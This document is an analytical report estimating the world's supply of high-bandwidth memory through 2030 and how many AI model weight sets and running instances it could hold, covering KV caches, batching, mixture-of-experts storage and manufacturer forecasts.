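# How many AI models the world's high-bandwidth memory can hold at once

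## What a running AI model keeps in memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of stacked chips mounted right beside an AI processor. The processor can read it many times faster than ordinary memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply and ship it to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package. In *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI describes HBM as the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025.

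A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, needs HBM whenever it runs. The model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every user. There are now often more than a trillion of them. The processor has to combine its input with the weights to produce any output, so it needs fast access to them. HBM also holds the working data for every conversation or task the model is handling at that moment. Elmeleegy (2026), in *More Performance From Every Byte*, an article for the chip designer Nvidia, describes weights and working data as competing for the same limited space. The world's stock of HBM therefore limits how many models, and how many sessions of them, can be ready to run at one time.

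### One request, from prompt to answer

Software first cuts the text of a request into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The context is everything the model has to take into account: instructions, documents, the user's question and whatever the model has already written. A simple question may come to a few dozen tokens. According to Elmeleegy, an agent that keeps calling tools and carrying the results forward can process up to 3 million.

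The chip processes a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it runs the whole input through the model at once. For each token, every layer of the model computes a key and a value, two short lists of numbers that let the model use information from that token when it processes later ones. The chip stores these keys and values in HBM, in what is called the KV cache. Without the cache, the chip would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token. Because prefill runs thousands of tokens through the weights at once, its speed usually depends on how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

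Decode, the second stage, produces the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip reads the weights from HBM, reads the whole KV cache, does comparatively little arithmetic, and adds one key and value per layer to the cache.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long both stages take for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes (GB). At the hardware's rated speed, prefill for an input of 8,000 tokens takes about a millisecond. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes almost nine-tenths of a second, because the rack has to read the same 500 GB from memory a thousand times. When Epoch AI fitted its timing model to 111 measured runs, the hardware reached only about 30% of its rated reading speed and lost another 5 milliseconds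 per token to communication and other delays. At that rate, the answer would take roughly eight seconds without any speed-up techniques, still far longer than prefill.

Memory capacity is how many bytes the memory can hold, and bandwidth is how many bytes per second the processor can read from it. Elmeleegy compares HBM to a warehouse, with capacity as the floor space and bandwidth as the loading docks. A chip may read far more data than it stores while running a model. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights and a prompt of about 128,000 tokens. The model's KV cache occupies about 40 GB. If the model then writes 32,000 tokens, the chip reads the growing cache at each step, for a total of about 1.5 million GB.

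### Why ordinary memory is too slow

Models run from HBM because it can be read faster than ordinary memory and disks, which are cheaper and far more plentiful. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives approximate capacities and bandwidths for the main types of memory. Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time it takes to read each one from end to end.

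| Type of memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack (the newest generation) | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 seconds |
| One DDR5 module (ordinary server memory) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds |
| One flash card (solid-state storage) | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes |

If a model's weights fill the memory and every token requires reading all of them, the last column shows how long one token takes. The HBM stack allows about 34 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Ordinary memory allows less than one a second, and with the flash card a sentence would take most of a working day. Adding modules increases bandwidth because each has its own connection, but it takes 32 of the DDR5 modules to match one HBM4 stack, and a current Nvidia chip has eight stacks.

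This makes ordinary memory unattractive for decoding at scale, though still usable. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) argues for an accelerator from Skymizer that uses DDR5 instead of HBM. According to the paper, a server with 16 of these chips costs about $28,000 and can run DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, for two users at about 20 tokens per second each. The chips' combined bandwidth is about that of one HBM4 stack. The paper is in effect a case for one product, but its figures fit the general pattern that a machine without HBM can easily hold a large model but can serve very few people with it.

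### Many sessions on one set of weights

Reading 500 GB to produce one token for one user would be wasteful, so large operators group sessions into a batch. Each time the chip reads the weights, it produces one token for every session in the batch. The number of sessions in the batch is called the batch size.

The gain from batching is large while contexts are short. In Epoch AI's example, each session's cache averages about 0.28 GB, so a hundred sessions add 28 GB to the 500 GB that the rack reads anyway. That is under 6% more data for a hundred times the output. But Patel and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that sessions in a batch share only the weights, and each needs its own KV cache. The cache grows in proportion to the context, so at 128,000 tokens per session, the hundred caches would total roughly 450 GB, nearly as much as the model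 itself.

The caches also grow as sessions run, so a session that fits in HBM when it starts may not fit a few hundred tokens later. Sessions can take turns using the processor, but they can't keep their caches in the same bytes at the same time. When HBM fills up, the server typically deletes some sessions' caches and recomputes them later. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) shows mathematically that a server that admits new sessions whenever there is momentary room can fall into a cycle of these evictions, which can reduce its output by up to half. A server therefore can't realistically run with its HBM completely full.

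Most large open models today use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, with 8 of the 256 experts in a layer selected. This greatly reduces arithmetic but not storage, because the next token may need any of the other experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. In a large batch, it also hardly reduces how many weights must be read from memory. If experts were selected at random, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in a layer at every step. The memory a model needs therefore depends on its total weights, and the smaller "active" figure that developers often advertise is a poor guide to it.

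No single chip has room for a model of this size. Each of the 72 chips in Epoch AI's rack has about 186 GB of HBM, so Kimi K2.6 needs three of them for its weights alone. Operators spread the model over a scale-up system, a group of chips linked fast enough to work as one large processor. The 72-chip rack is one such system, with 13.4 terabytes (13,400 GB) of HBM and a combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. Spread evenly, the model takes up about 7 GB on each chip and leaves the rest for KV caches. The rack could also hold 26 complete copies of the model, but that would leave almost no room for the KV caches needed to use them.

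### What counts as a copy of an AI

That last possibility shows why "how many copies are running?" is an ambiguous question. It can mean at least three things.

A *weight set* is one complete copy of a model's weights in memory. It does nothing until it receives a request, and it can serve many sessions.

An *instance* is one session with its own context and KV cache, such as a single agent working on a single task. Two instances on the same weight set have the same abilities and dispositions but no access to each other's context, unless someone passes messages between them. An instance is *resident* when everything it needs for its next token is already in HBM. An agent that is idle while it waits for a program to finish is still resident and takes up space as long as its cache stays in HBM.

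A *saved session* is the record of an instance that is not running. Servers used to delete the KV cache as soon as a request ended. According to Li and colleagues, many newer systems instead move it to cheaper storage, ready for the user's return. A server can also keep only the text and rebuild the cache by running prefill again. Either way, the session is stored outside HBM, so the number of saved sessions in the world hardly depends on how much HBM there is. A session of 8,000 tokens takes up a few tens of kilobytes as text and about 280 megabytes as a Kimi K2.6 cache.

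Suppose a company loads one 500 GB weight set into a rack, and a hundred customers each run an agent with a 5 GB cache. At eleven o'clock all the agents are busy, so there are one weight set, 100 instances and no saved sessions, and 1,000 GB of HBM is in use. At noon 99 of the customers go to lunch, and the server moves their agents' caches to disk. This leaves one weight set and one instance in 505 GB of HBM, plus 99 saved sessions on disk. Between eleven and noon, the number of weight sets stays at one, the number of instances falls from 100 to one, and the number of sessions, running or saved, stays at 100. If the company loads a second weight set after lunch to speed up the work, the number of weight sets doubles but the number of agents stays the same.

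Philosophers meet the same ambiguity when they ask what a user talks to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that the best answer is a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware instance. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes the abstract model, a single run of it, a conversation, and the larger software around them. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that a cluster often interweaves the computations for many different chats, so we can't assign each chip to a mind. To estimate how many digital minds there will be, Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts them as users encounter them, so one model on one cluster that converses as a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred. We can answer questions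 about memory without deciding which of these is the real AI, but we have to specify which one we are counting, because a weight set and an instance need different amounts of HBM, and a saved session on a disk needs none.

### Two questions about the limit

The number of weight sets and the number of instances that the world's HBM could hold at once depend on how much HBM the three manufacturers produce, how large frontier models are, and how much cache each instance needs for its work.

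That number may not matter much, because memory capacity may not be what limits how many instances can run. A rack can hold more instances than it can run at a useful speed. Elmeleegy argues that beyond some point extra HBM is wasted, because the rack is already running as many instances as it usefully can. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, since its newest chips have only about 3% more HBM than the previous generation, but the effect is real. Raw computing capacity isn't a reliable substitute measure either. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

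People who study AI labour treat the number of instances that can work at the same time as roughly the size of a new workforce. Some arguments about AI takeover start from the same number. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post, estimated that the chips used to train a model could later run about a million instances of it, and suggested that a million cooperating instances might together amount to a superintelligence. The post calculated the number of instances by dividing tokens per second and did not account for the memory each instance would need.

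## How much high-bandwidth memory is made, and forecasts to 2030

Nobody publishes a count of the world's HBM in bytes. Manufacturers report revenue, chip designers report what they sell, and analysts estimate how much silicon the factories process. Each can give a rough figure for output, but converting it into bytes requires some knowledge of how HBM is made and what buyers pay for it.

### From wafer to stack

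HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in every phone and server. A factory makes several hundred memory chips, called dies, on a 30-centimetre silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts them apart. Ordinary memory such as DDR5 places the dies side by side on a module, while HBM stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die that connects the stack to the processor.

Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) describe the extra steps in making HBM in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a report from the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The factory etches tiny holes through every die except the top one and fills them with metal to carry power and data up the stack. These connections are called through-silicon vias, or TSVs. The factory also grinds the dies thinner, puts solder bumps on both faces and bonds each die to the next, aligned to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. The equipment for making vias is the main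 bottleneck when a manufacturer converts an ordinary memory line to HBM, so the industry usually states HBM capacity as the number of wafers a month that can go through the via step.

One bad bond can ruin a whole stack. Stacking eight memory dies on a base die takes eight bonds, so if each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of stacks work (0.99^8). With twelve bonds, the figure is 89%, slightly above the 87% that Patel and colleagues print. Real losses rise faster with height, because small tilts that are harmless in a short stack add up in a tall one. Patel and colleagues think that manufacturers lose even more when making the dies themselves.

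A stack of HBM3E, the main generation of 2025, needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, far too many for a circuit board. TSMC therefore mounts the processor and its stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Stacks fit along only two edges of the processor because the other two carry its remaining connections, so designers who want more memory per chip ask for taller stacks.

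### What HBM takes away from ordinary memory

A wafer yields much less memory as HBM than as ordinary DRAM, partly because the vias take up room on the die. Patel and colleagues compare an SK Hynix DDR4 die, which holds 0.296 gigabits (Gb) per square millimetre, with the company's HBM3, which holds 0.16. A bit of HBM therefore needs about 1.85 times as much silicon, before counting losses in manufacture and stacking.

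Published estimates suggest that a bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary DRAM. According to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*, a collection of published industry figures, Micron disclosed in 2024 that the ratio is about three for HBM3E compared with DDR5. The market research firm TrendForce gives three to four, but its own figures for the industry imply slightly less. DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), which carries TrendForce's analysis, estimates that HBM will take 22% of the three big makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 and supply 9% of the bits. The other 78% of wafers would then supply 91% of the bits, so an ordinary wafer would yield 2.9 times as many bits as an HBM wafer. The same calculation for 2025 gives 2.5. Because the percentages are rounded, they are consistent with a ratio of three,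 but four looks high for today's mix. The ratio should rise as HBM4, which has larger dies, replaces earlier generations.

Manufacturers can also move wafers from HBM back to ordinary memory. Buyers and manufacturers set HBM prices once a year, while ordinary memory prices change every quarter and rose sharply from late 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, according to the same analysis, a wafer of DDR5 server memory brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. TrendForce expected manufacturers to divide their wafers based on the outcome of the HBM price talks for 2027. Those talks favored the manufacturers, and Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports a rise in the average price from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. HBM output in a given year therefore depends partly on what server, phone and laptop makers will pay for ordinary memory made from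 the same wafers.

### Three manufacturers and slow factories

SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures that Silicon Almanac lists. China is building its own supply, and Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, a Chinese maker, to match Micron's via capacity by the end of 2025, though for HBM2, which is several generations old. The estimates below exclude Chinese production, so they are probably a little too low.

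A new memory factory takes years to add to supply. Samsung planned to resume construction of its P5 plant in October 2025 and start production in late 2027 (TrendForce, 2025). In August 2026, Kim Sun-woo, an analyst at the Korean brokerage Meritz Securities, said that money invested then would raise output only after the middle or end of 2028, according to the Korean news article *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다* (박, 2026). SK Hynix attributes the delay to both construction time and the difficulty of the most advanced processes. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that the company planned to have its M15X factory at full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of its much larger Yongin site in full operation during 2027.

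Expansion plans also slip. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025) cited a report that Samsung would reach about 250,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. In November 2026, TrendForce expected Samsung's through-silicon via capacity to rise from 180,000 to 280,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. If the two figures measure the same thing, Samsung is most of a year behind the earlier plan.

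### Output in 2024 and 2025

Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset on AI chip components uses these figures as its annual totals. Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's share of the market. By this estimate, quarterly sales grew from $2.5 billion at the start of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025. The quarterly figures are less certain than the annual ones because suppliers rarely report HBM revenue separately.

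Dividing the market totals in dollars by a price per GB gives an estimate of the amount of memory. Epoch AI uses $12 to $15 per GB for HBM2e, an older generation that Chinese buyers stockpiled in 2024. At that price, the totals correspond to 1.2 to 1.5 exabytes (EB, or billion GB) in 2024 and 2.3 to 2.9 EB in 2025.

The second method counts chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's processors used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024 and 377,000 in 2025. If each wafer holds 29 Hopper processors or 15 of the larger Blackwell ones, it carries between 2,300 and 4,300 GB of HBM, given 80 GB on an H100, 141 GB on an H200, 192 GB on a B200 and 288 GB on a B300. At an assumed average of 2,900 GB per wafer for the 2024 mix of processors and 3,600 GB for the 2025 mix, Nvidia used about 0.54 EB in 2024 and 1.36 EB in 2025. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of HBM by value at 46% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, so world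 output comes to about 1.2 EB and 2.0 EB.

Amazon's chips provide another check on the total amount of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 Trainium2 chips in the four quarters of 2025. At 96 GB each, they hold 0.10 EB. Amazon had about 6% of the HBM market by value. If its share by capacity was the same, the total would be 1.7 EB.

The two methods agree for 2024. For 2025 the chip count gives a lower figure, probably because HBM3E cost more than HBM2e, so $35 billion bought fewer bytes than the first method assumes. Epoch AI's estimate that an H200 costs $3,480 to make also supports a higher price. HBM made up about 60% of all spending on AI chip components in 2025, and applying that share to the H200, which has 141 GB, gives about $15 per GB, the very top of the HBM2e range. However, TrendForce's average price for 2026 is lower, at $1.67 per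 gigabit, or $13.40 per GB. If buyers already paid that in 2025, output was 2.6 EB. A central estimate of 2.2 EB for 2025, with a range of 1.8 to 2.8 EB, covers most of this disagreement. For 2024, 1.3 EB is reasonable, with a range of 1.1 to 1.5 EB.

Much of the 2024 output did not go to the large American chip designers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US export controls took effect. If each stack held 16 GB, as Epoch AI assumes, those shipments totaled 0.11 EB, almost a tenth of the year's output. In 2025 the Chinese share fell sharply, and Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together received more than 90% of the HBM supply by value.

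In 2025, memory also became the component that limited how many AI chips the world could build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that in late 2024 and early 2025 the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, while HBM was easier to get. TSMC then expanded packaging quickly, and by the last quarter of 2025 the four used 84% of the packaging capacity and 97% of the HBM. TrendForce expects the gap to widen, with packaging capacity growing by 83% and the through-silicon via capacity of Samsung and SK Hynix by 42% between now and the end of 2027. Until then, at least, estimates of how many AI chips will exist can start from the supply of HBM.

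### Forecasts for 2026 to 2028

HBM output in 2026 can again be estimated in two ways, and the results differ by about a third. 金融界's *集邦咨询预计2027年存储器供应持续吃紧，同年HBM混合平均售价同比增幅可达121%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives an HBM market of $54.6 billion, up 58% on the year. At TrendForce's average price, that buys 33 billion gigabits, or 4.1 EB, though the market size and the price come from different analysts, who may not include the same things. The second method uses TrendForce's estimate that HBM grows from 8% to 9% of all DRAM bits. If total DRAM output rises by a fifth, HBM output rises by 35%, to about 3.0 EB. The midpoint of the two estimates is 3.6 EB.

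Factory capacity gives a rough physical check. At 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, a wafer has room for about 1,400 GB of HBM. TrendForce's figures for Samsung and SK Hynix add up to 380,000 wafers a month. If 60% of the silicon ends up in working stacks and Micron supplies 18% of the market, yearly output would be about 4.6 EB. That could be too low, because newer dies are denser, or too high, because factories rarely run at nominal capacity. It is the rate at the end of a year of expansion, so it fits fairly well with an average of 3.6 EB over 2026 as a whole.

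TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), the best forecast for 2027, projects that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow by 50 to 60% over 2026, still more slowly than demand. Applying that growth to the midpoint of the 2026 range gives 5.6 EB for 2027, and applying it to the two ends gives 4.5 to 6.6 EB.

Chip designers are responding by putting less memory on each chip than they had planned. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, to carry 1,024 GB. By June 2026 TrendForce was giving a figure of 384 GB per GPU, although part of the difference may come from what counts as one GPU. In August 2026 it reported that Nvidia was considering stacks of 8 dies instead of 12. 박 (2026) reports in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* that the shorter stacks cost 10 to 20% more per unit of capacity, because each still needs a base die.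 They let a designer build more processors from the same number of memory dies. This changes the world's total memory capacity little, though more stacks provide more bandwidth.

There is less evidence for 2028. The Korean article reports a forecast of about 55 billion gigabits, or 6.9 EB, which Meritz cites from Gartner and other market researchers, so the figure is third-hand. It is still plausible, because it is 23% above the central estimate for 2027, and the same calculation as before, applied to TrendForce's capacity figures for the end of 2027, already gives a yearly rate of 6.6 EB. If anything, 6.9 EB may be low, since it leaves little room for new factories to add output during 2028.

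Customers are asking for far more memory than the forecast. According to Meritz in August 2026, Broadcom was planning on 35 to 40 billion gigabits for 2028, Nvidia on 30 billion, Google on 20 billion and AMD on 10 billion. The total is 95 to 100 billion gigabits, or about 12 EB, but it may count some memory twice, since Broadcom designs Google's AI chips with Google and may be requesting memory on its behalf. Without Google's 20 billion, the requests are still 36 to 45% above the forecast. Buyers in a shortage also have a reason to ask for more than they need, because they expect to receive only part of what they request.

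An independent forecast of demand suggests that Broadcom's and Google's requests do overlap. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that the custom chips Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft design for their own data centres will need 35 times as many bits of HBM in 2028 as in 2024. If such chips took a tenth of the HBM made in 2024, they would need 4.6 EB in 2028. That is close to Broadcom's request alone (4.4 to 5.0 EB) and well below Broadcom's and Google's combined. Adding Nvidia and AMD brings demand to about 9.6 EB. Memory makers could come closer to meeting that demand by switching more wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, so the high case for 2028 assumes 40% growth, to 9.2 EB. The low case assumes 20% growth, to 5.4 EB.

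Most longer forecasts measure the market in dollars rather than bytes. Reuters' often-quoted *SK Hynix Foresees 30% Annual Growth for AI Memory Chips* (2025) reports a forecast of 30% annual growth in the market's value through 2030. Growth at that rate from $35 billion in 2025 would bring the market to $130 billion in 2030. That would buy 9.7 EB at the 2026 price but only 4.4 EB at the 2027 price, less than the central estimate of 5.6 EB for 2027. At the 2027 price, 5.6 EB would cost $166 billion, so the market may pass SK Hynix's 2030 figure three years early, mostly because of higher prices. Micron's December 2025 forecast, a market of about $100 billion in 2028, is also hard to convert to bytes. That amount would buy 7.5 EB at the 2026 price, close to the figure that Meritz cites, but 3.4 EB at the 2027 price.

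There seems to be no public forecast in bytes for 2029 or 2030. In the central case below, growth continues at 25% a year, slightly above the forecast for 2028. In the high case, it continues at 40%, about the rate at which Samsung and SK Hynix are now expanding via capacity. In the low case, it is 5% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, as might happen if the makers cut investment after a fall in demand.

### Shortage through 2030, or a glut by 2028

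SK Hynix said in October 2026 that it expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. It had just reported an operating margin of 80%, and it benefits in negotiating five-year contracts if customers believe that memory will stay scarce. Its forecast also covers all memory, including flash. Other evidence supports the forecast for the next two years. The research firm IDC (2026) expects shortages in key segments to last beyond 2027, and attributes them partly to makers deliberately limiting how much capacity they add. Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, reports that makers had allocated much of their 2027 capacity by August 2026.

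The contracts are the strongest evidence, because buyers have put money behind them:

- SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years, which cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices can move with the market, but only within an agreed range.
- Samsung has committed about 70% of its HBM capacity through 2031 to long-term orders, according to a Chinese broker that 金融界 cites.
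- Micron's balance sheet showed $12.9 billion in long-term obligations under customer contracts in September 2026, against $142 million a year earlier.
- Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly because of memory purchases over several years, as Sean reports.

The case for a glut is that memory makers have tended to invest when prices are high, and their new factories then open at about the same time. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' growing doubts in July 2026 and includes Yongin among the sites that could add supply from 2028. A few weeks earlier, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, had announced an investment plan of 800 trillion won, and memory shares swung on fears of oversupply, according to TechNews' *韓國砸 17 兆擴產嚇壞記憶體股* (2026). Counterpoint considers a sharp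 correction in memory prices possible in the second half of 2027, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Nvidia’s HBM Push Opens Door to $1.52 Trillion Memory Market Next Year*. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects a later turn, with the gap between supply and demand narrowing in 2027 and a possible pullback in 2029, according to Chiang's *Sigmaintell* (2026).

*HBM Memory Future* (Webb 2025), a talk by an independent analyst, explains how a modest slowdown can cause a large drop in orders. In a boom, customers order extra and build up inventory. When their own growth slows, they stop ordering extra and use up what they have, so a 10% fall in demand becomes a 30% fall in orders. Webb expected this to hold HBM revenue growth to about 20% a year in 2026 and 2027. Growth in 2026 was far higher, at about 58%, but the mechanism is real and forecasters regularly miss it. In November 2018 the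 industry's statistics body, WSTS, forecast that memory revenue would fall by 0.3% in 2019, but it fell by 32.6%. Forecasters also underestimate demand. In the summer of 2025 Samsung warned that supply of HBM3E would soon outgrow demand, but within months buyers were taking nearly all the HBM there was.

What buyers can afford may matter more than how many factories open. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the big cloud companies' capital spending will grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory will take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If their 2025 spending is set at 100, memory would take 93 in 2026 and 202 in 2027, while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall from 105 to 95. That drop is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's own forecast that AI chip shipments will rise by 54% in 2027, so the 68% may be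 too high. Even a somewhat smaller share could not keep growing for long, and cloud companies that run short of money would have to buy less memory or pay less for it.

Whether 2028 brings a glut or a continuing shortage matters less for a count of bytes than it might seem. A glut would mean that the makers had produced more memory than expected. Prices would fall, and the stock of HBM would probably be larger at the end of that year than under a continuing shortage. Output would suffer later, after the makers had cancelled factories, and the low case allows for this with slow growth in 2029 and 2030. Long-term contracts make an abrupt stop less likely, as long as the customers can pay. Growth could also fall short if ordinary memory became so profitable again that the makers gave HBM fewer wafers.

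### How much of the memory can run models

New HBM takes time to reach a working data centre. Epoch AI assumes that a stack goes into a chip package about eight weeks before the chip is sold, with a range of 8 to 16 weeks, and some stacks wait in Nvidia's storerooms before that. The buyer then has to install the chip and connect it to power. If all of this takes four months, HBM made in the last third of a year is not yet running when the year ends. In 2025, when output was rising quickly, the last four months accounted for about 40% of the year's sales.

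Some HBM stacks never reach use. Epoch AI models a packaging success rate of 95 to 99% for TSMC's older process and somewhat less for the newer one that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need. When packaging fails, the memory is lost too. Other stacks are in chips that can't currently be used. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, meant for Chinese customers who were waiting for export approval, and Epoch AI estimates that US restrictions had earlier stranded 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. Together these chips hold about 0.16 EB, or 7% of 2025 output. They may be sold later, so this is partly a delay. HBM also fails in use, and Patel and colleagues call it the leading cause of GPU failures. The estimates below are reduced by 10% to account for all these losses and delays.

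Retiring old chips makes little difference to the total. If operators scrapped every chip five years after its memory was made, by the end of 2030 they would have scrapped all the memory made through 2025, which in the central case is 3.8 EB of the 39 EB total. Because memory is so scarce, many operators will keep old chips for longer.

The largest unknown is how operators divide their chips among training, research and inference, since no public figures cover all operators. Training and inference are also getting harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, during which the chips hold weights and KV caches as they do when serving customers. Patel and colleagues describe inference as a huge part of this kind of training. The table counts those attempts as inference and assumes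 inference shares of 40%, 60% and 80% in the low, central and high cases. These shares are guesses, kept constant over the years for lack of a better estimate.

The totals start with 0.3 EB for 2023, when Micron put the market at about $4 billion. The last column is calculated by taking the total made by the end of the previous year, adding 60% of the current year's output, subtracting memory older than five years, and then applying the 10% deduction and multiplying by the share used for inference.

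| Year | Annual output (EB) | Total made since 2023, end of year (EB) | Available for inference, end of year (EB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.1 / 1.3 / 1.5 | 1.4 / 1.6 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.9 |
| 2025 | 1.8 / 2.2 / 2.8 | 3.2 / 3.8 / 4.6 | 0.9 / 1.6 / 2.5 |
| 2026 | 3.0 / 3.6 / 4.1 | 6.2 / 7.4 / 8.7 | 1.8 / 3.2 / 5.1 |
| 2027 | 4.5 / 5.6 / 6.6 | 10.7 / 13.0 / 15.3 | 3.2 / 5.8 / 9.1 |
| 2028 | 5.4† / 6.9 / 9.2† | 16.1† / 19.9 / 24.5† | 4.9† / 9.1 / 14.8† |
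| 2029 | 5.7† / 8.6† / 12.9† | 21.8† / 28.5† / 37.4† | 6.5† / 12.7† / 21.9† |
| 2030 | 6.2† / 10.8† / 18.0† | 28.0† / 39.3† / 55.4† | 8.0† / 16.8† / 31.4† |

Each cell gives the low, central and high case. A dagger (†) marks an extrapolation from assumed growth rates. The other figures for 2026 to 2028 are based on published forecasts. Every figure in the last column also depends on the assumed deductions and shares.

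Through 2027, how operators use their chips is more uncertain than how much memory factories make. Operators can also quickly change the split between training and inference, since the same chips can train a model one week and serve it the next. If they all moved every working chip to inference at the end of 2026, the central estimate of memory used for inference would rise from 3.2 to 5.4 EB, even with no new memory stacks.

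## How much memory the weights of a frontier model need

The memory a weight set needs is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the size of each one:

*memory for weights = total parameters × bytes per parameter*

A parameter takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Storing parameters with fewer bits, called quantization, reduces accuracy somewhat, and developers now limit the loss by training the model with the rounding already in place. Kimi K2.6 uses 4-bit weights natively, according to the model card that FriendliAI reproduces, so its 1 trillion parameters take 500 GB instead of the 2,000 GB they would need at 16 bits.

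Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has since released a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a better guide to the frontier. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October 2026 release as its July model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, the training that follows initial training on text. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for any one token. The formula gives 1,400 GB for its weights at 4 bits per parameter.

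SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists the model's published dimensions. Each of 92 layers contains 896 experts of about 33 million parameters. Together these experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters, or 97% of the model. Each token uses only 16 experts per layer, but all 896 have to stay in memory, so the memory needed depends on the total parameter count. Applying the formula to only the active parameters would give 52 GB, a twenty-seventh of the right answer.

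### What the formula leaves out

K3 stores only those experts at 4 bits. Each group of 32 weights also shares a scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight, and the attention layers and some other parts keep higher precision. If those parts are at 16 bits, the dimensions imply about 1,450 GB for the experts and 110 GB for the rest. The total of 1,560 GB is 11% more than the formula gives. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a popular program for running models, says K3 needs at least 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips. That fits the higher estimate, because eight B200s hold 1,536 GB, which would be enough for the formula's 1,400 GB but not for 1,560 GB.

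Operators also store some weights more than once. If one expert is busier than the others, its chip slows down the whole group, so servers can keep spare copies of popular experts on other chips. One spare expert per layer on each of 64 chips would add about 100 GB to K3, or 7%. Copies of attention weights can take far more memory. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the group behind another program for running models, describes a common layout in which every chip keeps all of K3's attention weights, about 72 GB. On 64 chips, the smallest group Moonshot recommends, the extra copies would take up 4,500 GB, nearly three times the size of the model. LMSYS splits the work differently to avoid this, and an operator short of memory would probably do the same. In *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to speed up K3's experts, every chip also has its own copy of the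 two shared experts that all tokens use.

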